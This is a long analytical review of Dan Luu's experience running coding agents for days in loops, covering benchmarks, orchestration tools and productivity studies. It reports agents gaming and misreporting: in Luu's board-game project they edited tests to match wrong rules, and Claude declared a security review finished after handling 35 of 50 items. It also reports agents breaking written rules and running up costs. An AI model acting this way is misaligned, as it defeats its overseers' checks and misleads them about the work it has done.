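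Yang and colleagues also say that models are far behind expert programmers, but their results on this are mixed. Sonnet 4.5 didn't win a single round against one expert's program. In another test, models had to beat a series of human-written programs ranked by strength. GPT-5 mini got to number 57 of 58 in one game and 260 of 264 in another. The researchers describe these as the best results, which implies that the numbers count up from the weakest program. If so, GPT-5 mini nearly reached the top of both lists.

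### Later tests of repeated improvement

The models in CodeClash date from 2025, but agents still have trouble building on their own work in more recent benchmarks. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), the pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round of changes to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. Fewer tasks lasted that long, which explains some of the drop. But when agents attempted rounds 3 to 8 separately, the pass rate stayed between 52% and 57%, so the later requests weren't much harder in themselves. Most of the trouble seems to have come from what the agents had built earlier.

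Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* also has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. By its strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints and the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28. Both met the core requirements about 70% of the time, so their programs usually did their main job but failed on something else.

Agents can also settle for a mediocre approach. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent using Opus 5 in a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After several failures, it concluded that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept repeating known recipes. In another game, the agent assigned hotel rooms without planning ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest, but in the next attempt it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

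Researchers who measure improvement can run into the same problem Luu had with his bot. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that 80–95% of rounds after the first left the code unchanged, but many of those rounds never ran because the loop stopped calling the model once a task passed and filled in perfect scores for the remaining rounds. Counting these rounds as failures to improve makes the better model look worse, because it solves more tasks early. Among tasks that could still improve, Claude Sonnet improved 42%, 36% and 22% in successive rounds, while the smaller Claude Haiku improved 16%, 7% and 9%. Some of the decline occurs because the easier tasks drop out first.

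Training may help agents keep making progress. In *AREX-2* (2026), an agent trained for long tasks kept improving throughout a five-hour limit on 188 programming problems, although its gains got smaller. Two other systems stopped improving after two to three hours. The researchers plotted each system's best score so far, which can't go down, so the results don't show how often a change made a program worse. The agents also got a score after every submission, whereas with Azul, Luu had to work out what to score himself, and this was a large part of the job.

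## Keeping agents working for days without supervision

An agent stops when its model gives a final answer, even if the job isn't finished. To keep working overnight, it needs a way to start again. Luu has used three such setups since 2024. Each could do more without him than the one before, but even the latest gets much less done if he leaves it alone for a week.

### From one script to groups of agents

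In mid-2024, before Codex and Claude Code existed, models wrote code but didn't run it by default. Luu used a short script that compiled the code, ran the tests and prompted the model again until everything passed. He didn't find this useful for work he knew how to do, but it let him put a small web game in a blog post without learning to build web apps. AI companies eventually built this loop into their products.

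In the second half of 2025, Luu tried leaving personal projects to Codex. He wrote a prompt something like "if X isn't done, implement X until complete" and queued many copies, which took about five seconds. If the agent stopped early, the next copy restarted it. He checked the logs and graphs a handful of times a day, usually found a problem, and queued a correction. A loop that never needed refilling would have saved him less than ten minutes a day. He now thinks his queue kept the work on track fairly well compared with more automatic loops, probably because he kept checking on it.

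In 2026 Luu moved to custom scripts that pass work between agents. For example, one group of agents decides what to do with each item on a list. The script then gives each item to another agent or group, limits how many run at once, and has a later step combine the results. Some scripts include a health check, in which an unusual metric triggers an agent that can look for the problem and fix it. Others have agents review progress after every iteration. He has agents write a new script for each long job, because the structure he needs varies so much. When something goes wrong, he tries to change the structure so it can't happen again.

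### The tools other people use

Many programmers were building similar things by then. *The Coming Loop*, an essay from June 2026, describes the common pattern, in which a program takes a task from a queue and gives it to an agent. When the agent stops, the program checks whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the program can continue the session, start a fresh one or send the task to another machine. The essay quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic saying that he no longer prompts Claude and that his job is to write loops.

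The simplest version is the *Ralph loop*, named in mid-2025. It repeatedly gives an agent the same full prompt, clearing the context (the text the model works from) each time. The agent can learn what earlier rounds did only from the files they left behind.

People also suggested that Luu use Conductor, a tool that gives each agent a separate workspace. He could have made it run his multi-stage jobs, but it wasn't designed for them, and having an agent write a script was easier.

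Gas Town, by the programmer Steve Yegge, is more ambitious. In Software Engineering Daily's interview *SED1908 Steve Yegge* (2026), he said that Gas Town puts Claude Code in a loop, just as Claude Code puts chat in a loop. Klabnik's *How to think about Gas Town* traces parts of its design to Erlang, a programming language known for systems that keep running when parts of them fail. Like an Erlang system, Gas Town has supervisors that monitor workers, and mailboxes for passing messages. Luu thought that Gas Town and similar tools seemed unreliable because agents had written so much of their code with little oversight.

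In August 2026, Yegge admitted that he "only ever wound up using" Gas Town "to build itself" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Luu added a note to his essay taking this as support for his impression. It's only partial support, because Yegge says Gas Town worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6. He mostly blames Opus 4.7, which he says always tried to adjust "just two more things" in Gas Town before starting real work. But he never used Gas Town to build anything else, so there is no other product by which to judge his claim that it once worked well.

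Yegge writes in *Steve's Press* that the company Kilo made a hosted version of Gas Town generally available in May 2026. He says in *Welcome to Gas City* that by that month he had finished moving his own work to a successor, Gas City. Julian Knutsen and Chris Sells wrote Gas City as a toolkit for arranging agents however a job requires, which is closer to Luu's approach. It also includes an exact replica of Gas Town.

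The large AI companies now sell their own versions. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which Claude writes a script for the task, and the script coordinates tens to hundreds of agents. Anthropic released it in late May 2026, and it is now on all paid plans. Luu thought it covered about half of his tricks, but he hadn't used it because he'd heard that each stage had to wait for the previous one to finish completely. If agents had 100 bugs to diagnose and then fix, and 99 diagnoses took five minutes each but one took two hours, no fix could start for two hours.

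One of the feature's commands, `parallel()`, does work that way. According to Anthropic's documentation, it starts a set of agents and waits for all of them. Another, `pipeline()`, works through a list item by item and can run more than one agent on each item, so a well-written script can probably avoid most of the waiting. Lynch still had a similar complaint about ordinary Claude Code sessions in October. Several times a day, he saw Claude Code wait minutes for tests to finish before it began drafting a message to go with the change.

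Codex has a *goal mode*, in which the user sets an objective and Codex keeps working until it judges the objective met. OpenAI moved the feature from an experiment to general availability on May 21, according to the Japanese site gihyo.jp (2026). Noqta reports that Willison called it Codex's version of the Ralph loop, though goal mode doesn't clear the context by default. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends the mode for jobs with a "verifiable stopping condition", such as moving a program to a new framework until a set of tests passes, and advises against using it for a loose list of unrelated work.

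In July, Luu found that goal mode sometimes failed because of a bug and pursued goals less well than his own scripts did. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) had reported in May that Codex could lose the prompt telling it to continue when the harness shortened a long transcript. Vaughan's workaround was to give Codex a series of smaller goals.

Luu guessed that most of his setup would be available off the shelf within a couple of months. He was roughly right about the tools that keep agents running. Dynamic Workflows, for example, can restart a stalled agent and resume an interrupted job. He has had less success finding a substitute for his own corrections.

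### What goes wrong when nobody is watching

After a few days or a week alone, one of Luu's loops usually still produces some useful work, but much less than if he had checked it daily. He hasn't measured this decline. The loops do best when he watches them and types corrections as they run. He had to step in less often when personas reviewed the work, but he was still needed.

Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria of Anthropic describe some likely causes in *A harness for every task* (2026). Claude may deal with only 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job done. It tends to favor its own findings when judging them. Details such as "don't do X" can get lost each time the harness summarizes a long transcript. Their remedy is to give separate agents narrow tasks and fresh contexts. This should help, but Luu's loops already used many separate agents and still got less productive.

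His most detailed example is a program for playing the board game Guards of Atlantis 2. The printed rules are hard to interpret. One card allows a second attack "on a different enemy hero", which seems to mean that the first target must also be a hero, but a note on the card says it needn't be. Other cards use the same wording without the note, and players are supposed to know that the exception applies to them too.

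Luu gave agents the game's rules, an unofficial list of questions and answers, a book of opening moves and comments from the game's Discord server. For about a month or two, they used the spare capacity of his $200-a-month account to look for and fix contradictions. An agent would find a rule that was wrong, fix it, and then change other rules to match. Sometimes it made a correct test incorrect. Eventually the program stopped getting more accurate, and the agents were only changing which rules were wrong.

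Pedro Oliveira had implemented the same game by directing an agent more closely. Comparing his version with Luu's exposed many of the remaining errors, with about ten bugs found in each. Luu's agents had been checking their work against ambiguous documents and against tests they could edit, so they had no fixed standard.

Qualities that nobody tests can also get worse while a loop makes progress on its main task. Luu found that his loops tended to keep adding unnecessary complexity. Over several days, each addition makes the next change harder, which may be one reason the loops slow down.

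Agents also leave programs running. In September, Luu asked for a simple lookup, and an agent started a text search that ran for 2 hours and 20 minutes before he killed it. The file had only 1,364 lines, but the search pattern made Perl try an enormous number of combinations. A different search engine finished in 0.7 seconds. The pattern was also wrong, so the result would have been useless. Luu already had a process that cleaned up after agents, but it didn't check for runaway Perl programs.

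This problem is common. Phoenix (2026), in *Parallel Worktrees Leak Dev Servers. Reap Them Idempotently*, describes finding more than 60 abandoned servers after months of running agents in separate copies of a project. The solution was to clean up each copy's servers when the copy was deleted. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that tests kept running at high processor load after Cursor had closed. On a machine that runs for days, leftover processes like these can slow down everything else, including the tests that agents rely on.

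An agent can also sit idle overnight waiting for an answer. Lynch started a long task before going to bed and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a *branch*, a separate line of changes in Git.

An agent that does too much can be more expensive. Dennis Snell used goal mode for what he expected to be a small task. After a few days, Codex reported that it had used tokens that would have cost $60 million without his employer's unlimited deal. When he asked again, the agent gave a figure of $200,000. Both figures came from the agent and they differ by a factor of 300, so neither is good evidence of the real cost. The provider's usage records would be a better source. Even the lower figure would pay for about 10,000 of Luu's $20 attempts at a Zstd decoder.

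OpenAI's guide calls goal mode a background task that users "don't need to monitor", which looks like bad advice given Snell's experience. Both goal mode and Dynamic Workflows let users set a token budget, which won't keep an agent on track but does limit how much a mistake can cost.

### Clearing the context

Advocates of the Ralph loop clear the context on every iteration so that earlier mistakes and abandoned ideas don't mislead the agent. Luu tested this on one problem in August 2026, and the medium-effort loops that kept their context did better on average than those that cleared it. The test was part of the comparison in which a single ultra run beat repeated medium-effort runs. Ultra's advantage was even bigger on time than on cost.

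Luu had been 80% confident of the second result. He reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably tried something like the Ralph loop, and that features such as goal mode don't clear the context by default.

Luu's plausible explanation is that clearing the context removes the agent's earlier reasoning but leaves the program it wrote, so the next agent can get stuck on the same bad first attempt without a record of what the previous agent tried. He often gets better results by throwing away a chunk of code and having an agent rewrite it from scratch. Michael Malis, who is rewriting the Postgres database in Rust, has noticed the same thing.

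Clearing the context may also have been better advice when people first suggested it. In late 2025 and early 2026, Luu often had to clear it during a long task, and he says he needed to less often as the tools improved. Even then, he cleared it only when there was an obvious problem, including while building his Azul bot.

### One failure in 100 rule-agent-days

Agents on long runs depend on written instructions, usually in AGENTS.md. Luu's agents broke a clear, strict rule once every week or two when he ran about ten at once. That is one violation per 70 to 140 days of agent work, which he rounds to one per 100 *rule-agent-days*, where a rule-agent-day is one agent working for one day under one rule.

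The expected number of failures per day is therefore

agents × rules / 100

If failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.99 raised to the power of agents × rules:

| Agents | Rules | Failures per day | Chance of a day with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | almost zero |

Someone who runs ten agents and reviews their work can handle one failure a day. For example, if an agent adds a library it was told not to use, the reviewer notices and has it removed. At the same rate, a thousand agents fail about 100 times a day, and they produce far more code than the reviewer can read. Automatic checks would have to catch 99% of those failures to let only one through each day.

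Serious failures also become routine at that scale. If one broken rule in 1,000 leads to lost data, ten agents would lose data about once in three years, and 1,000 agents would do so every ten days. Luu adds that the same failure rate can be unacceptable with only a few agents if nobody reviews their work and a mistake could do real damage.

The rate is a rough estimate. In another passage, Luu seems to count violations of any instruction, in which case the rate for each rule would be lower. But agents ignore some instructions much more often. In his September experiment, 8 of the 160 agents told to audit their code didn't, a failure rate of 5% in a single run. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, since a new model or a lost summary could make many agents break the same rule at once.

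In *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, Jeff (2026) recommends giving up on AGENTS.md because agents don't reliably follow its instructions at scale. Jeff instead uses tests and *linters*, programs that flag code that breaks set rules. These work better wherever a program can check the rule. Removing permissions can be better still, because an agent without access to the live system can't break a rule against changing it. For a rule like "don't make this needlessly complicated", which no program can reliably check, Anthropic's suggestion of a separate verifier agent for each rule is more useful. The verifier will also miss some violations, and it adds to the cost.

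### Agents that finished the job

Luu's loops slow down after a few days, but larger groups of agents have completed longer projects. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. That theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

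At Luu's rate, two dozen agents with ten rules would break a rule about 26 times in 11 days. A proof checker makes many such failures harmless by rejecting invalid steps. It also prevents much of the decay Luu describes, because an accepted result stays proved unless someone changes the definitions or earlier results it depends on, and the checker can detect any resulting damage. In the Guards of Atlantis loop, by contrast, an agent could replace a correct rule with a wrong one and change the test to match.

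Luu makes a similar point about software. He says that if every part of a job can only pass or fail, a programmer can write good enough tests and let agents work until everything passes, but he thinks few real jobs are like that. Proofs come closer, since a long or ugly proof still establishes the theorem.

The checker can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also had published proofs of both theorems to follow, although Axiom Math's agents found errors in some of them, mostly minor. With Azul, the rules and the winner were always clear, yet agents repeatedly chose bad approaches. The mathematical projects also had people directing them, and Anthropic's used a newer model than any in Luu's July essay. These differences all favor the mathematical projects, so comparing those projects with Luu's loops can't show how much the checker contributed.

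The translation of Bun into Rust is a case in between, since tests are a weaker check than a proof. Anthropic describes several stages, starting with a workflow that worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, information that Rust requires. Hundreds of agents then translated the files, with two reviewers for each file. A loop kept fixing the code until it built and the tests ran cleanly, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed. The agents again had a plan to follow, in this case the old code.

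The new version passed the tests but copied data unnecessarily, so another workflow ran overnight to find these copies and propose a fix for each, leaving the final review for later. Someone had to notice the problem and start the second workflow, much as Luu does when he checks on his loops.

Luu could now test the effect of a checker more directly, because he considers his Guards of Atlantis program reasonably reliable after the comparison with Oliveira's version. He could restart the project with two groups of agents, give only one group uneditable tests taken from that program, and see whether the other group still repeats work without making progress.

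## Judging how much work agents save, and for whom

Agents read every support ticket for Luu's pipeline, but he considers it meaningless to claim a speed-up over doing this by hand, because he would never have read every ticket himself. The speed-up by that measure would be "easily more than 1000000x", far above the 100-fold or 1,000-fold productivity gains that people sometimes claim from agents.

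Luu considers a fairer comparison, which is to estimate what it would take to run a traditional department that could fix as many bugs. That estimate could be off by more than a factor of ten, and no normal software company would have created such a department anyway.

Luu compares the big ratios to a driver's claim that covering 20,000 miles a year by car instead of on foot saved 6,000 hours, a 15-fold speed-up. The arithmetic is right, since the distance would take about 6,700 hours to walk at three miles an hour and takes about 440 to drive at 45. But the walking would take 18 hours a day, every day of the year, so without a car the driver would have lived closer to work or made fewer trips.

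Luu also cites a comment by the programmer Fabian Giesen about how feedback speed changes the way people work. If a result appears in a fraction of a second, Giesen just tries things. If it takes a few seconds, he first considers whether he will learn anything from the experiment. When it takes minutes or hours, he plans each run, takes notes and does other work while he waits, so mistakes become more common and waste more time. For even longer runs, he may need a meeting to get approval. Luu sees a similar change with agents. He now answers questions out of curiosity, such as how many users each support ticket represents, because an answer takes minutes of his time instead of days.

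### Three ways to measure the gain

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives a mathematical version of Luu's objection. It distinguishes the time AI saves on tasks people did before they had it, the time AI saves on tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work.

An example from METR (2026) shows how these differ. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still splits the day equally, but now produces four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each.

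The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, which makes the gain 50%. For the value of a day's work, METR uses

value = √(documents × pull requests)

which rises from 4 to 5.66, or 41%. In a second example, a pull request goes from five hours to one:

| | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
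|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The gain in value always lies between the other two if people divide their time well and know how much AI speeds up each task. Luu's million-fold figure is a gain on new tasks, so it is only an upper limit on the gain in value. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of engineers' time savings, because without AI the engineers would "build less, or build differently".

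METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the hours it would have taken without AI. Reading every support ticket may be partly a Cadillac task, although it does lead to bug fixes.

This framework also suggests that Luu goes a little too far when he says there is no point in discussing the ratio. Researchers can still get a lower limit by timing people on work they would have done anyway. But the two limits move apart as agents improve, so the lower one becomes less informative.

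### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models older than any Luu discusses.

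The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, as Willison reported at the time, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They believed it had made them faster, and on average their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown was measured with tools that few programmers still use. The mistaken estimates are a more lasting reason for caution, including about Luu's time savings, most of which are his own guesses.

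METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

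The trial probably missed the largest gains. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one said they avoided issues that would take AI two hours but a person 20. Another, in a comparison close to Luu's own, likened working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) therefore considers the measured speed-up a likely lower limit.

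*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These differences fit Luu's view that agents help far more with some tasks than others, but the speed-ups are far below 100-fold.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but about twice as valuable. Cunningham and Whitfill's model also predicts a larger gain in speed than in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistaken estimates, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

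### From lines of code to finished software

Larger studies use records of what programmers produced. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of all three tools depended heavily on what they counted:

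| Measure | After adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

One developer could honestly report a 17-fold gain and another a 30% gain from the same work. This supports Luu's distrust of single ratios better than anything in his essay.

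Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to people, who still have to review the code and prepare the releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that human effort. If code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1 and count equally, the output of one stage is

(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but with this elasticity the gain from adding code is limited whatever the weights.

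*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck inside companies. It used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Luu would expect this at companies that keep human review, and it supports his argument that better tests are needed to replace that review. The study didn't test such a replacement, so it can't show that one would work.

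Microsoft's results look better, though they measure an earlier stage of the work, merged pull requests. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted through the four months studied. The researchers used the records of colleagues who never used either tool to predict what adopters would have done without them. When they set the adoption date three months too early as a test, the method correctly showed almost no effect.

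Those engineers already had other AI tools, so 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent. Some told the researchers that they now took on work they would once have skipped, such as splitting up a huge test project, which raises Luu's baseline problem again. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI tools, a conflict of interest that Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose.

A count of merged work can also miss differences between models. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Their merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a Harvard paper. The better model may have made little difference to everyday work, but Luu noticed its advantage on a long project that Opus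 couldn't continue alone. A count of merged changes over a few weeks might not show that advantage.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that agents must have at least doubled a researcher's total output there, though some colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. That assumption is doubtful, because lines of code rose far more than any other measure on GitHub.

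Evidence on quality is thinner. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, with 228 developers in projects without agents as a control group. The 669 developers put as much effort into coding as before and tested slightly more. Their reviews became faster and less detailed, but so did the control group's. These results are mildly reassuring about developers' habits, but the study didn't measure how many bugs reached users.

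The newest randomized trial, described in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), gave 400 social scientists who write code for their work two months of free access to Claude Code. Over the following six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, and many people in the control group also used AI. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used it, compared with 35% of those without. The extra projects fit Luu's view that agents lead people to attempt more, though it isn't yet clear how many of those projects will lead to papers.

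*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants. A single study typically used five, so two studies can report different results without contradicting each other if they measured different things.

### Whether experts gain most

Luu thinks agents multiply people's productivity more when those people are relatively expert at the task. He hadn't expected this, and many comments he found online claimed the opposite, that anyone can now do anything. Max Bittker's explanation is that models are good at producing counterfeits, and experts can tell a counterfeit from the real thing. The fake bug video fits this explanation well, since a less experienced programmer might have accepted it.

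Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It rates users' expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who specifies exact bookkeeping rules can count as an expert and a senior engineer new to Rust as a novice. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for the others. Most of the difference was between novice and intermediate users, so a user may need only enough expertise to notice that something is wrong.

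But a success rate doesn't measure how much an agent multiplies someone's chance of success. If novices would succeed 1% of the time without an agent and experts 25%, then rates of 15% and 30% with one would mean that novices gained far more. Anthropic's sessions have no comparison without AI.

Experiments that do have one suggest the opposite. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three company trials with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with AI. Less experienced developers gained more, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. These trials tested autocomplete, which mainly saves typing. On GitHub, Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects for less active developers, including when the tools were agents.

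Other results are mixed. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied 160,097 developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024 and that experienced developers benefited most. At Microsoft, the newest and longest-serving employees gained more than those in between, though some of the newest employees' gains may have come from settling into the job.

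These studies and Luu mostly measure different things. A junior engineer at a large company is far more expert than someone who has never programmed. The company also gives that engineer suitable tasks and has colleagues check the results. A count of finished tasks doesn't include the time colleagues spend checking, and *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that novices who let AI write their code make more work for reviewers.

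Work that only looks sound can even reverse a result. Suppose an agent takes a novice from two features a month to six and an expert from four to eight. The novice's output triples and the expert's doubles. But if half of the novice's six features are unsound, the novice has gone from two good features to three, and the expert has gained more.

Luu's own projects don't all support his claim about expertise either. He knew nothing about game-playing programs when he started his Azul bot, and he used models to build web games without learning web development. His expertise in measurement helped with Azul, which makes it hard to define who counts as "expert at the thing they're trying to do". A fair test would give novices and experts the same tasks with and without agents, then have specialists grade the results without knowing who produced them.

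### Whether late starters get left behind

Luu argues that a programmer who starts using AI *M* months late is at most *M* months behind, and really less, because much of what early users learn, such as how to work around agents' failures, soon becomes obsolete. Luu is replying to people who have warned for years that programmers must take up AI immediately or be left behind.

The argument depends on a late starter learning at least as fast as an early one did, which seems reasonable because newer tools need fewer tricks. It also depends on most of the early user's knowledge becoming useless. Suppose people learn at a steady rate and half of what they know becomes useless every six months. Someone who starts a year late begins about 6.5 months of learning behind, and a year later the gap is 1.6 months.

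But if a quarter of the knowledge never expires, the gap shrinks towards three months and stays there until the late starter learns faster. Luu expects some of his techniques, including measuring the right thing and fixing causes instead of symptoms, to remain useful until agents can solve whole problems better than he can.

This is the best objection to his argument, but it gives little support to the people who say to start today. Luu learned to test and measure long before he used agents, so a programmer can acquire those skills without agents. Starting early can also interfere with learning. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among people who used it for explanations instead of handing over the work.

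Someone who waits still loses whatever the agents would have produced in the meantime, and Luu thinks this short-term output must be the real benefit of starting now. At Microsoft's rate of 24%, a year's delay would mean losing nearly three months' worth of merged changes. An early user might also turn that output into money or a better job, an advantage that would remain after the tricks became obsolete.

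### Why people disagree about agents

Luu thinks people talk past each other about agents more than about most subjects, partly because some people insist that nobody does a particular thing, and that anyone who says otherwise is lying, when he or someone he trusts is doing it. He finds their disbelief understandable, because many positive claims about AI are false, the wildest ones spread furthest, and many of the people making them have money at stake.

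People also need different levels of reliability. Luu imagines an AI that solves an open mathematical problem once in 100 attempts and produces gibberish the other 99 times. A mathematician would be delighted, but a team whose AI code reviewer was right that rarely would turn it off. The difference depends partly on how easy it is to recognize a good result. If a proof checker can identify the correct proof and each attempt costs $20, a solution costs $2,000 on average. Someone who had to read 100 code reviews to find the good one would be better off reviewing the code themselves.

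Many programmers want much closer control than Luu does. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes 13 experienced developers whom researchers watched at work and 99 who answered a survey. They planned the work, supervised the agents, gave them only a few tasks at a time and kept them away from complex tasks. Someone who works this way has to deal with each mistake personally. Luu tries to build a system that tolerates mistakes, as programmers routinely do with unreliable networks or disks. The same agent can therefore seem useless to such a developer and valuable to Luu.

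Advice from someone who runs ten agents can also be wrong for someone who runs a thousand, because a failure rate that is tolerable with ten becomes intolerable at that scale.

Some people conclude that agents can't do a task when the problem is their own setup. Bittker has seen users with an old model, too many add-ons or an unusual programming environment. Others keep everything in one enormous chat full of abandoned ideas. A careless phrase can also lead the agent to attempt something harder than the user intended, such as building player matchmaking before the game works. Some users don't know what they want, so they keep changing the requirements and the project makes no progress.

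These explanations are plausible, but they come from two people who get good results with agents, and it is easy to blame any bad experience on the user's setup. METR's first trial is a reason for caution, because its developers were skilled and worked on code they knew well, yet still misjudged whether AI was helping them.

### Customer service and home-made apps

In 2015, Luu argued that AI could displace workers without being very good, because it competes with the service that companies are willing to pay for. He now says that over the past year, his typical remote customer service conversation with an AI was better than his typical one with a person. Luu thinks a well-paid person would have done better in all but perhaps one of those cases, but companies don't want to pay for that.

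One customer's experience can't show how many jobs are at risk. Chen and Stratton found no measurable job losses at software companies after they adopted coding agents, in data through March 2026. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

Luu also expects trouble for some commercial software. He and his friends play board games online in apps that agents wrote for him. A simple card game took seconds of his time, and most others took no more than a few hours. He prefers his versions to Board Game Arena, the largest platform, which can block a player's move if someone else clicks at the same moment. US copyright doesn't cover game rules, so he can copy them if he leaves out the artwork and logos. He also mentions Josh Bleecher Snyder, a programmer who made a shopping-list app while out shopping.

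These apps don't need to do as much as the products they replace. Luu's only has to work for a few friends, and he doesn't promise that it will work for anyone else. A platform also lets people play against strangers, which matters less to Luu because he doesn't enjoy it.

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this change in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps hasn't increased, and a growing share of them fail to find even a modest audience. That could mean many of the new apps are bad. An app that someone makes for six friends would also look like a failure in these figures, if it appeared in a marketplace at all.
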